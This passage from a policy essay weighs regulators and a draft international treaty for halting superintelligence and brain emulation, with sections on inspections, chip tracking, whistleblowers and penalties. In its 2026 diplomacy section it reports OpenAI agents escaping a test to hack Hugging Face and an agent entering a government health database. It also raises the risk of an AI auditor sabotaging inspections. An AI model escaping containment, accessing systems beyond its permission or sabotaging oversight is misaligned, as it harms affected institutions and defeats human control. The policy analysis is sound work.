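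One argument for having two regulators is that their duties could conflict. An AI regulator exists to protect people from dangerous systems, if necessary by deceiving those systems in tests and destroying the ones that fail. An emulation regulator might also have to protect the emulation. If one authority did both, the safety of millions would nearly always outweigh the welfare of a single emulation that may not even have a mind, and perhaps nobody at the authority would argue for the emulation. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a related problem because it both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety, and Congress split those jobs between two agencies in 1974.

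A combined body might also neglect emulation, a tiny field with no crisis, or apply the secrecy and security clearances of AI regulation to brain laboratories that depend on sharing data. Britain considered a similar merger, between the HFEA and the authority that regulates human tissue, but ministers dropped the plan in 2007 after a parliamentary committee warned that it would weaken the expertise of both.

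For now, two separate authorities seem better than one. The AI authority would be large and is needed urgently. The emulation authority could begin as a small committee within the body that already licenses animal experiments (in Britain, the Home Office). The two would share a register of large computing projects, so the AI authority would notice anyone assembling enough chips for a detailed human emulation. Each would have to report discoveries that might matter to the other, and the AI authority would take any case that didn't clearly belong to either.

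That division would make less sense after a convincing mouse emulation. By then the two technologies might overlap too much to separate, and ordinary AI systems might have interests that need protection too. It would then be better to divide the work by duty, with one authority to protect people from artificial minds of every kind and another to represent the interests of those minds.

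## What would an international authority look like?

A national authority has no power over laboratories in other countries, and several countries have companies working towards AGI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but left everyone else free to continue, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

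These estimates cover only the time rivals would need to reach the point where the leaders stopped, and superintelligence might still be much further away. If the rivals then continued at the leaders' old pace, the ban would delay superintelligence by roughly the length of the original gap. A source in the dispute over cryptography cited estimates of only 90 days, so the gap may have shrunk since 2025. But followers learn from leaders' models and publications, so Chinese progress might slow once nobody was ahead. An American halt could therefore delay superintelligence by more than the length of the gap, though hardly by the decades that Scher and colleagues think may be necessary.

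A national ban can also help start a treaty. President Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature less than three years later. Sanders and Casar's bill would also start in the United States. Roll Call reports that it would require the new AI department to work with the State Department on international agreements against superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

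Unlike with AGI, national laws can for now do a lot to slow brain emulation without a treaty, because hardly anyone is racing to develop it. The field is tiny, and nobody has committed the money that a human emulation would need. If the country with the strongest laboratories banned emulation projects, other governments might see no reason to replace them, and the delay could last many years. This could change if a ban on AGI succeeded and made emulations more valuable.

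### A coalition run by two countries

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would create a coalition of the countries that join. Its Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of a technical body. The council could act only if all its members agreed, and any member could veto the technical body's decisions.

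The council could admit more members. Scher and colleagues leave the choice to negotiators, but expect candidates to include countries with particular influence over AI development. The Netherlands is an obvious example. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty notes that most AI chips depend on machines made only by ASML, a Dutch company. But each new member would have a veto, so Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small enough to act quickly.

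The Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. Its Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once, but the council could dismiss them at any time. Seven divisions would handle jobs such as tracking chips, checking how owners use them and collecting intelligence from member countries.

One of the seven divisions, Research Controls, would apply Article VIII. It is the most inclusive part of the organisation because every member country has a representative there. But the draft does not explain how these representatives would vote, and the council could overrule them. The division would work with an agency in each country that kept in touch with researchers whose work was close to what is prohibited, punished violations and received reports of accidental discoveries. A student who accidentally found a much cheaper way to train AI could then report it to the agency instead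 of publishing it online.

Ordinary members would have little power. They could raise complaints, suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years, but an amendment would bind every member as soon as the council agreed to it. A country might therefore join and later be bound by rules it had never accepted, and many parliaments would probably refuse to ratify such a treaty. Letting a large majority of members block an amendment would meet much of this objection without giving any single country a new veto.

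The veto could stop a mid-sized training run, which needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, but it could also stop the limit on training from being lowered. The old limit would then stay in force while better algorithms made it less effective. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, after three years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could achieve what takes 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> today. The Director-General's thirty-day emergency power would not solve this. It would be safer for the limit to fall automatically, perhaps by two-thirds a year, unless the council agreed to keep it unchanged.

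Members could not sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries that stayed out. Those countries could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the coalition might end that too. If they pursued superintelligence anyway, they would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack. Scher and colleagues propose such strong measures because India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement meant to stop the spread of such weapons. The world has lived with those exceptions, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

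Taiwan needs special treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a country. It isn't a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets nuclear inspectors in under an arrangement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

The draft is fairer in one respect than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. The United States and China would have to obey the same training limits as other members, though members would not have equal power to change those limits.

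### Lessons from the nuclear and chemical inspectorates

Two existing organisations do similar work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has enforced the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997.

| | Draft AI coalition | IAEA | OPCW |
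|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States and China first, then others | About 180 countries | 193 countries |
| Governing council | United States and China, with room for more | 35 countries, some chosen for their nuclear expertise | 41 countries, elected by region |
| Votes needed | All council members | A majority for most decisions, two-thirds for the budget | Two-thirds for important decisions |
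| Staff | Unspecified | About 2,500 | About 500 |
| Yearly budget | Unspecified; council members pay | Somewhat over €400 million; all members pay | Roughly €80 million to €90 million; all members pay |
| Inspecting a suspicious site | All council members must agree | The agency can request access, but a country may refuse | The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it |
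| Responding to a violation | Tighter limits, sanctions, or force by members | Report to the UN Security Council | Suspend a member's rights, recommend sanctions, or refer the case to the UN |

Scher and colleagues compare their Executive Council to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's "Board of Governors". The treaty has no such board, so they must mean the IAEA's. The resemblance is slight because no country has a veto on the IAEA's board. In June 2025 that board found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China voted against the motion, which would have been enough to defeat it under the draft treaty's rules. The vote did not settle the dispute, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

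The difference is even greater for short-notice inspections, which Scher and colleagues say they modelled on the chemical convention. When one country accuses another of hiding chemical weapons, the OPCW's council has twelve hours to stop the inspection, and neither country may vote. The draft AI treaty requires unanimous approval from its own council before an inspection can go ahead, so the United States could veto an inspection of an American data centre. Scher and colleagues rely instead on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to watch each other, with access to everything the technical body learns. That may satisfy the two governments, but other countries, such as Brazil, would have to trust them.

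Still, the chemical convention's stronger rule has had little practical effect, because no country has ever requested one of these inspections. Governments may fear that an accused country will retaliate, or that inspectors will find nothing and leave the accuser embarrassed. The draft treaty also includes routine inspections, which avoid this problem because nobody has to make an accusation.

An AI inspectorate would need far more inspectors than either organisation has. The world's chips amount to perhaps 40 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill 400 data centres of 100,000 each. Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector on duty at every centre day and night would take about 4,000 inspectors, since each post needs about five people to cover all shifts. The IAEA has fewer than 300. Cameras and sensors could reduce the number needed, while keeping smaller centres open would increase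 it.

At €150,000 a year each, 4,000 inspectors would cost €600 million. That is more than the IAEA's whole regular budget but tiny compared with the value of the chips. At Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 40 million chips would be worth $1.25 trillion. The world could easily afford the inspectorate. The greater risk is that, because two countries would pay for all of it, either could cripple it by withholding its share.

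The OPCW's first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, lost his job after the United States, which paid about a fifth of the organisation's budget, turned against him while he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention. In April 2002 members voted 48 to 7 to remove him, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The Director-General of the AI body would be more exposed, because removing Bustani took a campaign among dozens of governments and the AI body's head would answer to only two. Requiring published reasons and a vote of all members for a dismissal would offer more protection.

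### Two rival designs

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed looser limits. He leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies. Aguirre would cap training at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times the draft treaty's Strict Threshold. He would also cap how fast anyone may run a system, at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, the combined full speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. Below those caps, developers would face heavier safety duties as their systems combined more autonomy, generality and intelligence. The makers of the most dangerous systems would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful.

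Much of this would work through national regulators and courts, so an international body would have less to decide. The higher cap would also disrupt fewer companies. But if Scher and colleagues are right that nobody can predict which training run will be dangerous, a cap a thousand times higher is much riskier. Aguirre's limit on running speed does fill a gap in their draft, which provides for monitoring the use of existing models but sets no general limit on it.

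More recently, *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) called on every country to adopt measures that it could introduce individually and immediately. Each would license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. Countries would also bar companies from their markets if they failed to meet basic safety requirements. The threat of exclusion gives countries without leading AI companies some influence, because American developers want customers in Europe and India. It would do less to restrain a military laboratory or a company that kept its best model for its own use.

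A second design would give an international body much more power. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban everyone else from developing it and share the benefits, which would give governments something in return for stopping their own projects. But the design also concentrates the danger in one laboratory, which would be a valuable target for spies or anyone trying to seize power. Scher and colleagues object that an international organisation wouldn't know how to align advanced AI, because nobody does.

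The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. America would have given up its bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, refused to accept inspections before America disarmed. A consortium for AGI would face the same problem while one country was ahead, because that country would want controls on the others before it handed over its technology. Miotti, who now runs ControlAI, has since emphasized prohibition. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

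### What emulation would add

An authority that also covered brain emulation would need neuroscientists, microscopists and specialists in laboratory animals. Its inspectors would visit tissue stores and university imaging rooms as well as data centres. AI and emulation inspections would overlap once someone tried to run a detailed human emulation, because AI inspectors would already be at any site with enough chips. Such an emulation would use little more than 1% of the running speed allowed under Aguirre's cap, so the cap would not stop it.

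The leading countries would be different too. Scientists in Britain and the United States have done much of the fly mapping. German laboratories pioneered many of the methods for tracing neurons, Japan supplied the supercomputer for the mouse cortex simulation, and German, Japanese and American companies make many of the best electron microscopes. A council of the United States and China would leave out several countries whose cooperation would matter most. British or German scientists would have good reason to resent two governments having a veto over their brain research, particularly if those governments cared mainly about AI.

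Besides helping to prevent a takeover, international rules could protect emulations from mistreatment. If one country banned cruel experiments on emulations, a company could copy its emulation to a country that didn't. The embryo-editing companies that considered Honduras would have had to move staff and equipment there, whereas moving an emulation would only require copying a file. A treaty could set minimum standards of treatment and forbid members to export emulations to countries that ignored those standards.

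Negotiating all this now would slow down an AI treaty for the sake of a technology that may be decades away. The treaty could instead require members to report large emulation projects and to open separate negotiations after a convincing mouse emulation. Britain, Germany and Japan should have full votes in those negotiations.

### One authority or a treaty for each technology?

A single world authority might cover AGI, emulation, mirror life and the most dangerous pathogen experiments. It could respond to a new danger without waiting years for a new treaty. One set of lawyers and one confidential channel for informants could serve every field, and someone would be responsible for discoveries that crossed between fields.

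But this authority would need power over research that nobody has yet imagined, and few governments would agree to that. A dispute over one technology could also wreck cooperation on the rest. Suppose governments had a 70% chance of agreeing on each of four technologies, and the chances were independent. They would agree on all four only 24% of the time, so a treaty that required agreement on everything would usually fail. Combining subjects sometimes helps, because a country can give way on one in return for a concession on another. However, the countries that lead in AI need little from those that lead in brain mapping.

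Nuclear diplomacy first produced the IAEA, then the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and later agreements between Washington and Moscow to reduce their arsenals. Scher and colleagues put everything into one text for illustration, but they expect that in practice separate agreements would cover different parts of it.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which took effect in 1983, offers a middle way. It is a general framework to which countries add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. In 1995 they used it to ban lasers designed to blind people, before armies had adopted them widely. That is an encouraging precedent for early bans, though few governments badly wanted these lasers.

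Governments have found it much harder to agree on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. They have discussed these weapons under the same convention since 2014. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the latest conference, in Geneva in November, ended without firm rules. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, although the UN Secretary-General and many governments wanted binding rules. The convention gives governments a place to negotiate, but it works by consensus, so a few reluctant military powers can hold up an agreement.

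The most practical arrangement would probably be a separate treaty on AI, written so that later agreements on emulation or mirror life could share its staff and legal protections. Each agreement would have its own council and voting rules. If AI negotiations failed, countries could still ban mirror life, which has far fewer defenders.

### A staged route to the treaty

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt their whole treaty at once. They sketch six stages, as one possible path:

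1. The American and Chinese leaders promise to avoid certain uses of AI and never to be the first to use it in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Both countries begin tracking chips.
2. Officials set up secure lines of communication. Each year the two countries tell each other in confidence about their most important AI systems and data centres, and they give notice of large training runs.
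3. They negotiate limits on training and research while testing ways to check compliance. Other countries start to take part.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its effects on jobs and power.
6. The world puts the solutions into practice and builds superintelligence under continued supervision.

The early stages are useful even if the later ones never happen, since a secure line could keep governments from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. But this route may take too long. The IAEA opened less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, but the first treaty to cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent talks. By the time governments agreed, better algorithms could have made the draft's training limits far too high.

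### The diplomacy of 2026

MIRI's summary suggests that an alarming near miss could create the political will for a treaty. One occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 speeches at the United Nations' annual meeting of world leaders that September mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

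On 21 September a UN scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, according to Aguirre's statement. President Trump disagreed, condemning what he called a "globalist scheme to control" the technology, Roll Call reported.

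France then used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of accidents. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international discussion must not "drift toward global governance". On the same day, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database.

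Two days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also created what the White House called the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The name suggests more than the governments agreed to. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had adopted the term. But the Chinese government called the talks simply an AI dialogue in its own account, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Because the term is now used this broadly, negotiators who want to ban superintelligence will first have to make clear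 that they don't mean all AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to deal with its security risks together. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they agreed on basic safety measures and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

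The two governments have completed parts of Scher and colleagues' first two stages. They have a channel for incidents and an understanding about military decisions that extends a 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. They have not announced any promise about cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids, or any duty to give notice of training runs. It is unclear whether the dialogue met by its November deadline. The United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute was unresolved. The draft treaty would let members buy chips if they accepted monitoring, so the United States might one day offer to ease its export limits in return for monitoring. At present, the limits give China a reason to build its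 own chip industry, which would make chips harder to track.

Trump has rejected global control but made deals directly with Xi, and the draft treaty also starts with two governments, each holding a veto. His position is therefore less of an obstacle than it sounds. But the treaty would require him to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres and give up a race he says America is winning, and he agreed to nothing close to that in 2026.

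Senator Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a ban on superintelligence with Xi. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wanted an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", which could be an easier first step. The British legislators who support Sobel's bill also want a treaty, but their government has rejected the ban itself.

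## How could forbidden research be detected and punished?

The "basic inspections" that Khanna wanted would work better on data centres than on research. Inspectors can count chips, but a few people with a few computers can do a lot of AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods governments could use. Most are forms of verification, which means ways for one party to become justifiably confident that another is keeping the rules. The paper uses the draft treaty as its example and does not specify exactly which research would be prohibited.

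Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project, as the United States did when it built the first atomic bombs, with hidden data centres and professional security. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek has some of the best researchers, but everyone knows where it is and it generally obeys the law. Rogue academics and other small groups may believe strongly in their work, but would probably progress slowly unless they found an entirely new approach. Methods that work well on one of these can be useless on another, since auditing OpenAI would not reveal what happens in a secret military laboratory.

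### How little equipment a discovery needs

In 2025, Peter Barnett, a colleague of Scher's, catalogued 36 improvements in training methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power researchers had used to develop each one. About half had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in total.

That half would have fallen within the draft treaty's limits on unmonitored work, which are 16 H100-equivalents and 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Eight H100s running at half their maximum speed perform 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in about 35 hours. The eight chips cost about $250,000 in 2025, which many university departments could afford but most hobbyists could not. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

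The other half of the improvements needed more computing power, and Barnett found that the amount needed for the compute-heavy ones had been doubling each year. AI developers report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones. A group trying to improve on the best models would therefore have to test its ideas on more chips, which would make the group easier to detect. Researchers still disagree about how much a shortage of chips would slow such work.

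### Twenty-eight methods

Scher groups the methods by target and ranks them informally within each group, weighing their usefulness against costs such as the loss of privacy.

| Target | Number of methods | Strongest methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering | Small projects leave few traces |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Code review by AI, resident auditors | They cover only organisations that inspectors know about |
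| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs | They cover only chips that inspectors know about |
| The spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Nobody can reliably measure the most that an AI can do |

Whistleblowers are probably the best defence against secret projects. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government laboratory would pay no penalty, so rewards would need other funding. Informants might also need to leave their country. The draft treaty would oblige members to offer them and their families asylum, forbid reprisals and cancel any contract requiring silence. Scher and colleagues left cash rewards out of the draft because governments might object to paying people to betray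 their own countries.

The chance that a whistleblower exposes a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each member of a project has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. A project with 100 people would have a 95% chance of exposure within three years, and one with ten people would have a 26% chance. Both figures may be too high, since the rate of useful defections from the Soviet programme that included Biopreparat was about 4,000 times lower than the assumed 1%.

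Intelligence agencies could intercept messages, recruit informants, and look for unusual hiring or chip rentals. They could start with the people who have the right skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Agencies can also learn from what researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists no longer published on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Agencies would learn less from such silence today because AI companies already keep many of their methods secret.

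Inspectors could also interview researchers, but lie detectors would not help them much. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A lie detector sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent employees. Scher thinks that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, but this test would lead to investigations of 200 innocent people for every spy it caught.

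For companies that have declared themselves, Scher's first choice is to have an AI read all their code, experiment records and research documents. It would report only what looked like prohibited research, so foreign inspectors would not have to see commercial secrets. This requires confidence that the AI sees everything, that nobody can fool it, and that it is not itself sabotaging the inspection. The last assumption is awkward for a treaty motivated by distrust of AI.

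Human auditors could work at the company full-time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978, normally two at each. A resident auditor can ask questions and may notice things that no record would show, but auditors who share an office with staff for years can become too friendly to suspect them. The company would also register its research plans in advance. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make deliberate ones easier to prove, because a scientist who kept a project off the register could hardly claim to have misunderstood the rules.

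Reviewing training runs is the most useful method for declared chips because it can hinder even a project that nobody has found. A secret group might discover a better algorithm on a few chips and then want a large data centre to make full use of it. Under the treaty, nearly all large data centres would be monitored, and inspectors would check the code of each run for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of prohibited research. The draft's list of permitted techniques serves the same purpose, but neither measure affects a group that has enough chips of its own.

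The last group of methods is meant to keep dangerous tools and knowledge from spreading. For example, a treaty might limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data, so that the model would be poor at AI research. It would probably also be poor at ordinary programming, which is one of the main things people pay AI to do.

Governments could set up whistleblower channels and interviews almost immediately, but Scher and Thiergart (2024) found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the vast majority of the verification approaches they reviewed needed years of development. They were more hopeful about data centres that inspectors could enter, because physical access can often substitute for the missing technology.

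### Data centres that nobody has declared

Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. Intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and the search may become quite difficult below 100.

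At half their maximum speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the Strict Threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about twelve days, and 100 would reach it in about four months. Models trained with that much compute already exist, so a hidden cluster would not immediately produce anything new. But it could run many of the experiments that the treaty forbids, and it would become more dangerous as algorithms improved.

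Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards and rely less on searching for buildings. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip until someone installs it in a declared data centre. Chips already sold are harder to track. The draft treaty gives members 120 days to find theirs and move every large cluster into declared facilities.

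Even a very good inventory would miss many chips. If the world has 40 million H100-equivalents, an inventory that is 99.9% complete misses 40,000 of them. Most would probably be scattered among thousands of owners with no plans to build anything dangerous, but if one government held them all, it could pass the Strict Threshold in about seven hours. The chips wear out or become obsolete after several years, so the problem would shrink if inspectors kept control of new production.

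### When AI does the research

A secret project today needs both chips and experts, and either can reveal it. Scher points out that once AI can do most AI research, a project will need only the chips. It won't have to recruit famous scientists, and hardly anyone will be able to report it. Whistleblowing, the best method against secret projects, would then lose much of its value.

The number of chips could also be small. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that each of its eight-chip servers generated about 14,800 tokens (pieces of words) a second when answering users. If an AI doing research generates 50 tokens a second, 100 chips could run well over a thousand copies at once. More capable models may need more computing power per copy, and the copies would need more chips for their experiments. Still, a cluster that intelligence agencies would struggle to find might run as many AI researchers as a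 large laboratory employs.

Automating research would help inspectors in one respect, because they can read everything an AI writes on a monitored chip, while few people would accept the same surveillance of human scientists. Many companies already use automatic filters to detect customers who want help with weapons, and could extend them to prohibited AI research. Proving to a foreign government that the filters cover every chip would be much harder.

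In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence research much by themselves, which made monitoring easier. That judgement looks out of date, because the leading companies now hand so much of their research to AI. A treaty signed now would need to include monitoring of how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, and that becomes more important with each year of progress.

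### What a brain scan would leave behind

Brain emulation would be much easier to detect, at least until someone has mapped a human brain. A scan at a resolution of ten nanometres records at least one data point for each cube of that width. A human brain, with a volume of about 1.2 litres, contains about 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> such cubes. A mouse brain, at about half a cubic centimetre, contains about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

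These figures imply 10<sup>15</sup> data points per cubic millimetre, or one petabyte (a thousand terabytes) if each point takes one byte. Existing scans roughly confirm this. The scan of the largest human sample mapped so far, about a cubic millimetre, took up 1.4 petabytes. It had finer detail within each slice but much thicker slices, so its data points were not cubes.

At one byte per point, a mouse brain would fill about 17,000 hard disks of 30 terabytes each. A human brain would fill 40 million, close to the total capacity that manufacturers ship worldwide in a year. At $15 per terabyte, the disks alone for a human brain would cost $18 billion. A project could reduce the storage it needed by compressing the images, or by deleting them as soon as software had traced the neurons. Doubling the width of each cube would also cut the data to an eighth, but would make the thinnest connections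 harder to follow.

The microscopes would be even more conspicuous. At the earlier estimate of 192,000 microscope-years for a human brain, a ten-year project would need more than 19,000 electron microscopes. It might need even more, because the estimate assumes that each microscope records about 200 million data points a second. The microscope that scanned the human sample recorded roughly 125 million to 190 million, and each data point covered only about half as much tissue as the estimate assumes. Only a few companies make suitable microscopes, so a regulator could ask them to report large orders.

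Suppliers, funders and many people in the field would probably notice a project to emulate a mouse brain, even though satellite images would not reveal its 20 microscopes. The scanning would take about four years, so governments should have plenty of warning. This makes a mouse emulation a practical trigger for stricter rules.

Swelling the tissue first would weaken this advantage, because swollen tissue can be imaged with light microscopes, which are common in ordinary laboratories. But scanning a human brain would still be a large project. Tissue that swells to ten times its width has a thousand times the volume, so the brain would become 1.2 cubic metres of gel to slice, stain and image.

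After the scan, there would be much less evidence to find. A human connectome has perhaps 250 trillion to 500 trillion synapses. At ten bytes each, the finished map would take up 2.5 to 5 petabytes, which fits in a single rack of disks. Intelligence agencies could still find a detailed emulation running on 20,000 H100s, but not a compressed one running on 15. Inspectors should therefore concentrate on scanning, even if the law forbids only running the emulation.

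### Why no country has requested a challenge inspection

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another member of hiding a laboratory can request a short-notice inspection, known as a challenge inspection. No member has done so, although the United States has repeatedly accused Russia of breaking the convention.

Nobody can be sure why governments have held back from requesting inspections, but they have good reasons besides the fear of retaliation or embarrassment. A country that requests an inspection has to explain its suspicions, which may reveal a spy or a tapped phone line. The inspection may also miss a real violation. The accused country can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, and may cover equipment that it says is secret for unrelated reasons. A guilty government could then present the result as proof of its innocence.

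Members can also take gentler steps than a challenge inspection, such as asking each other for explanations or asking the inspectorate for technical help. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, Britain invited inspectors to confirm which nerve agent the attackers had used, but did not ask them to search Russian laboratories. Each year without a challenge inspection also makes the first one look more hostile.

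Scher and colleagues improve on the convention in some ways. Their draft would require a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country could face up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the United States and China would both have to approve every request, and the accused country could reject individual inspectors. A day's notice may also be too long, because computer files are easier to remove than a chemical plant.

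Routine inspection quotas might solve the political problem, because they require no accusation. The New START treaty of 2010 let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 inspections a year of the other's declared nuclear bases. Both sent inspectors regularly until the pandemic interrupted the visits in 2020. Under an AI treaty, the United States and China could each have ten visits a year to undeclared sites of their choice in the other country, and be expected to use all ten. The main obstacle would be military secrecy, since each government would fear that the other was choosing sites in order to spy on them.

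### Punishing people and companies

Sanders and Casar's bill would punish attempts to break or evade its bans, as well as actual violations. Cappelletti notes that the maximum sentence of 20 years in prison would apply only in some cases. Sanders and Casar say this penalty is similar to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But American law sets a minimum of 25 years for making an atomic weapon without permission, so the bill's penalty is milder than the one for the closest comparable crime.

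The sponsors call the dissolution of a company the "corporate death penalty". The threat would frighten investors, who could lose everything, but officials may hesitate to use such a severe punishment. In 2002 an American court convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing an investigation. The firm collapsed, and most of its 28,000 American employees lost their jobs. Three years later the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Prosecutors then became much more willing to settle with large companies instead of putting them on trial. Dissolving an AI company would also leave its models and chips behind, and the government would have to stop a buyer from using them to continue the work.

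Research on ordinary crime suggests that lawmakers should focus less on severe punishment and more on catching offenders. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in 2013 and found that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. A 5% chance of 20 years in prison and a 50% chance of two years both amount to one year on average, but the second probably deters more crime, partly because people care less about the distant future.

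Most of this evidence concerns crimes such as theft and drunk driving, and AI researchers may behave differently. Even a short sentence or a ban from the profession might deter some of them, because they have well-paid careers to lose. Others might accept a long sentence for the chance to build something they believe will save the world. Still, the finding suggests that a government with a fixed budget should fund inspectors and rewards for informants before prisons.

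Researchers also need to know what is illegal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill already covers AI in use today. If so, prosecutors would have to choose a few offenders from an entire industry. Companies might then worry more about displeasing the government than about breaking the rules, which is a poor way to deter dangerous research in particular.

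Punishment works better if it leaves people a reason to stop. Someone who faces the maximum sentence for a small violation risks no extra punishment by going further. Governments could reduce the sentence for anyone who halts early, and promise immunity to the first member of a secret project who reports it. Competition authorities use such promises against price-fixing cartels, because each member then has to worry that another will confess first.

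Scher expects that making frontier research a crime would cut the total effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, since investors as well as researchers would leave. Scher calls this estimate speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced. The remaining researchers would also find it hard to share results, hire help or buy equipment, so each might get less done than before.

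If the estimate is right and progress is proportional to effort, the law would greatly slow progress. At the historical rate, better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for today's abilities from the Strict Threshold to the Monitored Threshold in about 4.2 years. With 10% of the effort, that would take 42 years. But progress may not be proportional to effort, because a smaller field can concentrate on its best ideas. If progress rises only with the square root of effort, the same 10% would take about 13 years. Automated research could shorten this further, since a few people with many AI researchers could do far more work than the same number of people alone.

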